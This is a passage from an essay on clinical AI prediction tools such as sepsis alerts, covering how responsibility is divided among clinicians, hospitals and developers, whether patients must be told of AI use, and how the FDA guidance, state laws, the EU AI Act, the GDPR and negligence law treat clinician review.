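The patient's wishes are also the best reason for requiring a human decision here. One man might accept months of treatment for a 10% chance of going home, while another would refuse to live with severe brain damage. Even an accurate probability of survival doesn't account for these preferences. Nurses in the heart-pump interviews often worried about patients' quality of life after the operation, but hesitated to press these concerns with senior physicians who focused on survival. A hospital could order the scan automatically and let a prediction prompt the conversation, but a person has to hold that conversation, because withdrawal should depend on what the patient wants, as far as anyone can find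 out.

### Blame without control

It is usually unfair to blame people for something they could not have known about or prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Hughes, Iacovides and colleagues warn of the same risk in healthcare.

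Toro-Tobon argues that requiring a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In his thyroid example, a doctor who follows the tool's false warning may order a needless biopsy, but this can look like caution. A doctor who overrides a correct warning delays a cancer diagnosis and may face a claim. The doctor therefore has a personal reason to accept the output even when it seems wrong, which defeats the purpose of the review.

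He also points out that regulators treat diagnostic tools in radiology as medical devices, whereas many risk scores in emergency departments are locally developed and unregulated. So doctors may carry the heaviest burden when they use the tools that others have checked least. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) likewise finds that regulators and hospitals can do some of the checking, but much of it falls to the clinician in the room.

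#### The case for professional responsibility

Many clinicians think they are responsible when they act on a prediction. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, most participants thought clinicians should ultimately be responsible for patients' outcomes. One doctor accepted that he signs the orders but asked, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" A review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 13 papers that leave responsibility with the clinician. Two others noted that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision.

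There are good arguments for this view. Society gives doctors powers that other people lack, such as prescribing, and patients usually cannot check how doctors use them. If responsibility were spread widely, each person might also take less care. Some cancer doctors in *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* feared that future colleagues would feel less responsible for decisions made with AI. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* holds that physicians remain ultimately responsible for their decisions, as they do when using any other decision aid.

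But comparing the model with other aids supports a narrower duty for the doctor. A doctor who receives a blood result must respond to it sensibly and question it if it does not fit the patient. If the laboratory's machine was faulty and nothing looked wrong, we blame the laboratory. By the same standard, the doctor is responsible for how they used the 15% figure, and the people who built, bought and configured the model are responsible for whether it was fit for clinical use.

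#### Dividing responsibility by control

McCradden and colleagues offer a useful way to divide it. They compare a model to a drug, which helps only at the right dose and in the right patients. A model similarly needs a defined use, a suitable threshold, tests in different groups of patients, known limits and continued monitoring. They cite research on Sepsis Watch, a sepsis system whose success depended heavily on nurses who persuaded care teams to respond. Different people control these elements, so each can answer for the failures they could have prevented:

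| Failure | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The model underestimates risk in patients like the woman | The developer, by testing it on such patients, and the hospital, by running it silently first |
| The alert threshold is too high | The hospital committee that set it |
| The nurse has ten alerts and one hour to review them | The managers who set staffing levels |
| The doctor sees pus in the wound but relies on a low score | The doctor |

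Price's short-term proposal fits this division. According to The Regulatory Review, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and continued monitoring, so that clinicians are not set up to fail.

When several parties share responsibility, each may blame the others. The hospital can reduce this risk by answering to the patient first and settling matters with the developer afterwards. One party's blame also need not reduce another's. If a developer hides a known fault and a doctor ignores obvious signs of sepsis, both can be fully to blame for the same death.

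### Telling patients and letting them refuse

A patient cannot ask anyone to answer for a prediction she has never heard of. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, disputes the widely accepted view that clinicians must tell patients when they use machine-learning systems. He considers only systems that advise a clinician and do not change after launch, so his arguments do not cover software that acts alone.

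He first considers the risks to patients, since models can be biased or fail in a new hospital. He replies that a hospital should not use an unsafe model at all, or should give it only a small role, and that telling patients about the risks would shift the burden onto them. He also sees a double standard, because doctors do not warn patients about their own biases. His argument is persuasive for serious faults that a hospital could fix, but less so for risks that remain after good testing. Doctors routinely discuss such risks when they prescribe drugs.

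Another argument is that patients need the information because it could change their decision. Hatherley answers with a comparison from the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, who points out that doctors also rely on half-remembered lectures, colleagues' habits and their last 30 patients, and nobody expects them to list these influences. Hatherley adds that preferences alone cannot create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their minds on learning that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. However, the source of a diagnosis, unlike the doctor's sexuality, has a bearing on whether the diagnosis is right. Cohen's comparison works well when the doctor weighs a score with everything else, but badly when the score largely determines the decision.

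Patients might also need to know because a model can have values built into it. An insulin-dosing system may be designed to keep blood glucose tightly controlled, while the patient cares more about avoiding dangerous lows. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that a responsible clinician will still discuss the options, provided they know which values the system contains. A doctor who does not know why the hospital chose a 10% threshold cannot meet that condition.

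Hatherley's strongest point is that a hospital could use disclosure to avoid responsibility, by telling patients that it uses AI and then treating this as permission to use a poor model. But a hospital can inform patients and remain responsible for the model, just as it remains responsible for surgery after a patient signs a consent form.

#### What patients want

The available surveys concern breast screening. In a large Dutch survey published in 2021, the public did not support letting AI read mammograms without a radiologist. In a smaller survey of members of American patient-advocacy groups, most respondents were comfortable with some use of AI if a person also read the scan, but most also worried that a doctor or a program might hide uncertainty from them or ignore their values. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed, and people who join advocacy groups may not be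 typical patients. The answers support keeping a person involved and being open about uncertainty, but they do not show how many patients would accept more errors in return.

Hospital leaders have not settled whether to disclose AI use to patients. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) presented a debate in September between Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer, the head of the company K Health, and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, a US government health research agency.

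A reasonable duty to tell patients about a prediction would grow with the prediction's role in their care. For a score that runs in the background, a general notice and honest answers to questions may be enough. If an alert brought the doctor to a patient's bedside, the doctor can mention it in a sentence and then explain what the examination showed. If software makes a decision alone, the patient should know before it takes effect and know how to reach a person.

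#### A right to refuse

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They base it on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that a few companies will come to control diagnosis. Hatherley objects that this would let patients refuse almost anything. People also have rational concerns about how insurers manage care, but they cannot simply opt out of it. Hospitals might also have to run two sets of equipment, since scanners and heart monitors increasingly have machine learning built in.

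These objections apply mainly to a right to refuse any use of AI. A right to refuse a decision made entirely by software is much easier to honour where a clinician is available. Where none is available, refusing may mean a longer wait or a less accurate test, and the patient should know if it does.

The woman can already refuse the antibiotics. If she also refuses to have a sepsis score, the hospital could mute her alerts while still recording her vital signs. She would lose the early warning, so her nurse might have to check on her more often. The hospital should tell her this before she chooses, and should not promise extra checks that it doesn't have the staff to do.

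## What the law asks of the clinician

If the woman on the surgical ward sued over her care, a court would ask whether the people treating her acted as competent clinicians should. Other laws apply before anything goes wrong. How American device law treats software depends partly on whether a clinician could check its advice. Under European AI law, the requirements depend on how risky the product is, and under data protection law, they depend on whether a person really made the decision. These laws differ on when software is making a decision rather than informing one.

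### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to oversee. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

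1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

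The type of data matters because a single blood glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA accepts a continuum between the two. It treats software that checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for deterioration as a device.

The third criterion comes closest to separating advice from decisions. Software meets it by supporting the doctor's judgement, for example with a ranked list of treatments, and fails it by directing the doctor to give a particular one. According to the law firm Covington, the previous guidance, from 2022, seemed to require a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend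 a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

Covington points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute or explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. Such software is therefore still legally a device, and the FDA could enforce the rules later.

#### Reviewing the basis for a recommendation

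To let clinicians review a recommendation independently, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients, list its inputs, and explain in plain language how it works and how they tested it. The output should also show which of the patient's data are missing or unexpected. The doctor reading the woman's 15% prediction would need to know that it used her heart rate and white cell count, that she had no lactate result, and whether the developer had tested the model on surgical patients, but would not have to follow every decision tree.

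One of the FDA's examples is software that fails only this criterion. It suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram, which is not urgent, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. But doctors cannot see which parts of the record it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most. The FDA therefore treats it as a device.

Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion no matter how much information the developer supplies. The FDA reasons that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases when they have no time to consider other information.

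The FDA illustrates this with two versions of the same software. One predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this version. The other predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and it remains a device under FDA oversight. A doctor can disregard either prediction, but has less time to question the 24-hour one.

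The FDA does not present 24 hours as a general limit. It also treats a model that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, without saying how far ahead the model predicts. Covington notes that the agency has not defined the term. The FDA's position on sepsis is clearer. Its list of devices includes software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional. The woman's alert appears to belong in this group.

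*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by another law firm, Cooley, calls this reasoning controversial because doctors routinely make urgent decisions. It adds that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one source, a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The experiments with biased predictions and flawed ChatGPT advice provide newer evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice, but none of them compared urgent decisions with unhurried ones.

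Doctors can also do some of the review months before they receive an alert, for example by learning how the hospital tested a sepsis model. At the bedside they still have to check the patient's data, but counting a pulse takes only a minute. The FDA's assumption is more convincing for checks that require an examination or a careful reading of the record.

These criteria determine which software the FDA regulates, but they do not require a clinician to review each output. A doctor could approve an exempt program's advice with one click. The FDA has also authorised software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the photographs. The clinician's review is a main safeguard for exempt software, but the exemption depends on what the developer intends and does not require anyone to check that the review happens.

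### State laws that require review

States license health professionals and can therefore regulate how they use AI. A Texas law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 1188, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI according to the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI.

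The Texas duty concerns records. It clearly applies to a diagnosis that software drafts for the patient's chart. What the duty requires is less clear when a doctor glances at a 15% risk of sepsis, decides not to act and writes no note.

Illinois passed a stricter law for psychotherapy in 2025. A licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, or generate treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved. This requirement applies only to mental health care. Neither law sets a minimum time for the review. States can also relax their own rules, as Utah did for prescription renewals.

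### Oversight under the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis model would normally be high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

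- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

An on-the-loop system could satisfy these duties, because they do not require anyone to approve every output. The same article has a much stricter rule for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, but not for medical predictions. With limited exceptions, nobody may act on a match from one of these biometric systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

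Article 14 mentions automation bias, but awareness of the problem may not be enough to solve it. In experiments by Qazi and colleagues, physicians trained to check AI output still did worse when given flawed recommendations. A developer that took Article 14 seriously would test whether clinicians catch errors when using its display, not just add a warning to the manual.

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. Its central duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026). The hospital must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. "Support" could reasonably include enough staff to answer the alerts, but the Act sets no staffing level.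 The duty does fall on the hospital, which can hire more staff, rather than on the individual nurse.

#### Dates and possible changes

These duties do not yet apply to the sepsis alert. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, including emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
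| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A developer that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study, done when the main deadline was still August 2026, in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

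Some systems may remain exempt from the duties for longer. If a developer has sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that system without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. Hospitals and developers often retrain sepsis models on newer patients, and these models would lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant change.

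Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI systems of any kind, not only high-risk ones. Under the 2026 amendments, they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The separate, stricter requirement for competent and trained overseers of high-risk systems still takes effect in 2028.

The amendments also let the European Commission limit some requirements for high-risk systems where device law gives equal or better protection. The requirements it can limit include Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where such limits apply.

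Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would free medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could later add requirements through other legislation. Under this proposal, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply directly to the woman's alert. The device industry's trade body, MedTech Europe, reports in its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* that governments insisted on keeping medical devices under both the AI Act and device law in the 2026 amendments, and that the industry is now pursuing the issue through the revision of device law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on that revision in December.

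### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies to hospitals, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. European data protection authorities have given decisions that affect access to health services as an example.

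Article 22 of the GDPR allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Decisions based on health data also require safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Other parts of the GDPR allow hospitals to use health data to protect the life of someone who cannot consent, but Article 22 does not include this among its exceptions. A hospital that wanted software to start treatment for confused patients with sepsis might therefore need specific legislation.

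In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that a risk score can itself be a decision, even when somebody else acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. An applicant asked for information about the score after a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that lenders made the decisions.

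The referring German court had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant might have no effective way to challenge the score, since the lender could not explain it and the agency would not count as having made a decision.

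If doctors nearly always followed the survival cut-off in the hypothetical ECMO example, the score would determine access to treatment much as SCHUFA's score determined access to credit. The TREWS sepsis alerts look less like SCHUFA's score, because clinicians confirmed only 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An agreement rate would be a poor test because it does not distinguish doctors who examined every patient from doctors who clicked "approve" without looking and so arguably left the decisions to the software.

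The SCHUFA judgment also concerned a contract and two separate organisations. A hospital often both runs the model and treats the patient, so the patient knows whom to ask for an explanation. That weakens the reason for treating the score as a separate decision, though the hospital's whole process could still be automated in practice.

The question is harder for patients who never trigger an alert, like the man in the next bed with a 7% risk. Software alone decided that no one would be alerted about him. A lawyer could call this an automated decision with serious effects. The hospital could answer that he still receives ordinary care, and that the alert system only adds to it. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle who is right.

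If a clinical score counted as an automated decision, patients would also have a stronger claim to an explanation. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that people can ask for an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula would not be enough.

### Liability for following or overriding

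A patient who sues a clinician for negligence has to show that the clinician owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and harmed them as a result. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances, so a clinician can make a mistake without being negligent.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen work through what this means for AI advice. The patient comes to harm in four of their scenarios:

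| AI recommends | Doctor's response | Was the advice right? | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | No | No |
| Standard care | Rejects it | Yes | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Follows it | No | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Rejects it | Yes | No |

A doctor who gives standard care is probably safe from liability, whatever the AI recommends. Price and colleagues conclude that the law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. Patients then lose the benefit of AI when it correctly recommends something other than standard care.

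A risk score is harder to fit into this table because there may be no accepted response to a 15% risk of sepsis. The doctor could face a claim for giving unneeded antibiotics after a false alert or for leaving sepsis untreated after overriding a true one.

As in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, fear of being sued encourages doctors to follow the software, even for a patient whose own treatment threshold is 20%. If a doctor overrides a correct sepsis alert, the patient's record will contain a timestamped warning.

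#### Experiments with mock jurors

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care and a physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, physicians gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

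Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient:

| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
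| AI found it, radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

An AI system that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection, while one that found the problem made the radiologist look considerably worse. In the brain bleed case, telling participants how often the system's alarms were false reduced that effect. This matters for sepsis alerts because a jury would hear about the one true alert but, unless told, would not know that the doctor had seen six false alerts for every true one.

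Participants in both experiments read short summaries. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. But they suggest that doctors have more reason to worry about overriding a correct warning than about making the same mistake as the software.

#### Court decisions and other defendants

Courts have decided few cases about AI in patient care, so Mello and Guha relied largely on cases about injuries involving ordinary software when they reviewed the law in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools* (2024). They expect patients to struggle to prove what was wrong with the design of a complex model.

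Courts can also change what they expect of doctors. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a patient had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye specialists did not routinely test people under 40 for it, but the Supreme Court of Washington State found her doctors negligent because the test was simple and harmless. A court could one day reason the same way about a doctor who did not use an accurate model. Sepsis alerts are a weak candidate for such a ruling at present, because they produce many false alarms and the evidence that prediction models save lives is uncertain.

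A patient can sue the hospital as well as the clinician, arguing that it chose an unsuitable model, failed to maintain it or left too few staff to respond. In the United States, suing the developer is often harder. The developer usually owes its duty to warn to the doctor, who is supposed to pass the relevant information on to the patient. Federal law also blocks many state-law claims over devices that have gone through the FDA's most demanding approval process.

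A new EU product liability directive will soon give patients another way to claim compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. The patient has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, provided the patient shows it is likely. This would help the woman if the model was faulty, but not if it gave an accurate 15% risk and her doctor responded badly.

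### What the laws assume about review

All these laws rely on clinicians being able to judge a prediction, but they do different things to make that possible:

| Law | Assumption about clinicians | How it supports or enforces this |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | They can check advice if they have information and time | Developers provide the information; urgent software remains a device |
| Texas and Illinois laws | They will review AI output if the law requires it | Review becomes a condition of using AI |
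| AI Act | They can oversee a system but may rely on it too much | Developers design for oversight; hospitals provide trained staff with authority and support |
| GDPR | A genuine human decision protects the patient | Restrictions on significant decisions made without one |
| Negligence law | A competent clinician would have responded reasonably | Compensation after harm |

The AI Act comes closest to meeting the four conditions for effective oversight proposed by van de Sande and colleagues: knowledge, authority, the ability to intervene, and time. It covers the first three, but provides for time only if "support" includes it. The FDA gives more weight to time when it classifies software, but its guidance does not require hospitals to give clinicians more time.

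Managers of a ward where staff had six minutes for each alert could be liable for negligence if a patient could prove that the lack of time caused the harm. The patient would need evidence about staffing and the other alerts on the shift. A case against the nurse is easier to begin, because the patient's record shows who dismissed the alert and when.
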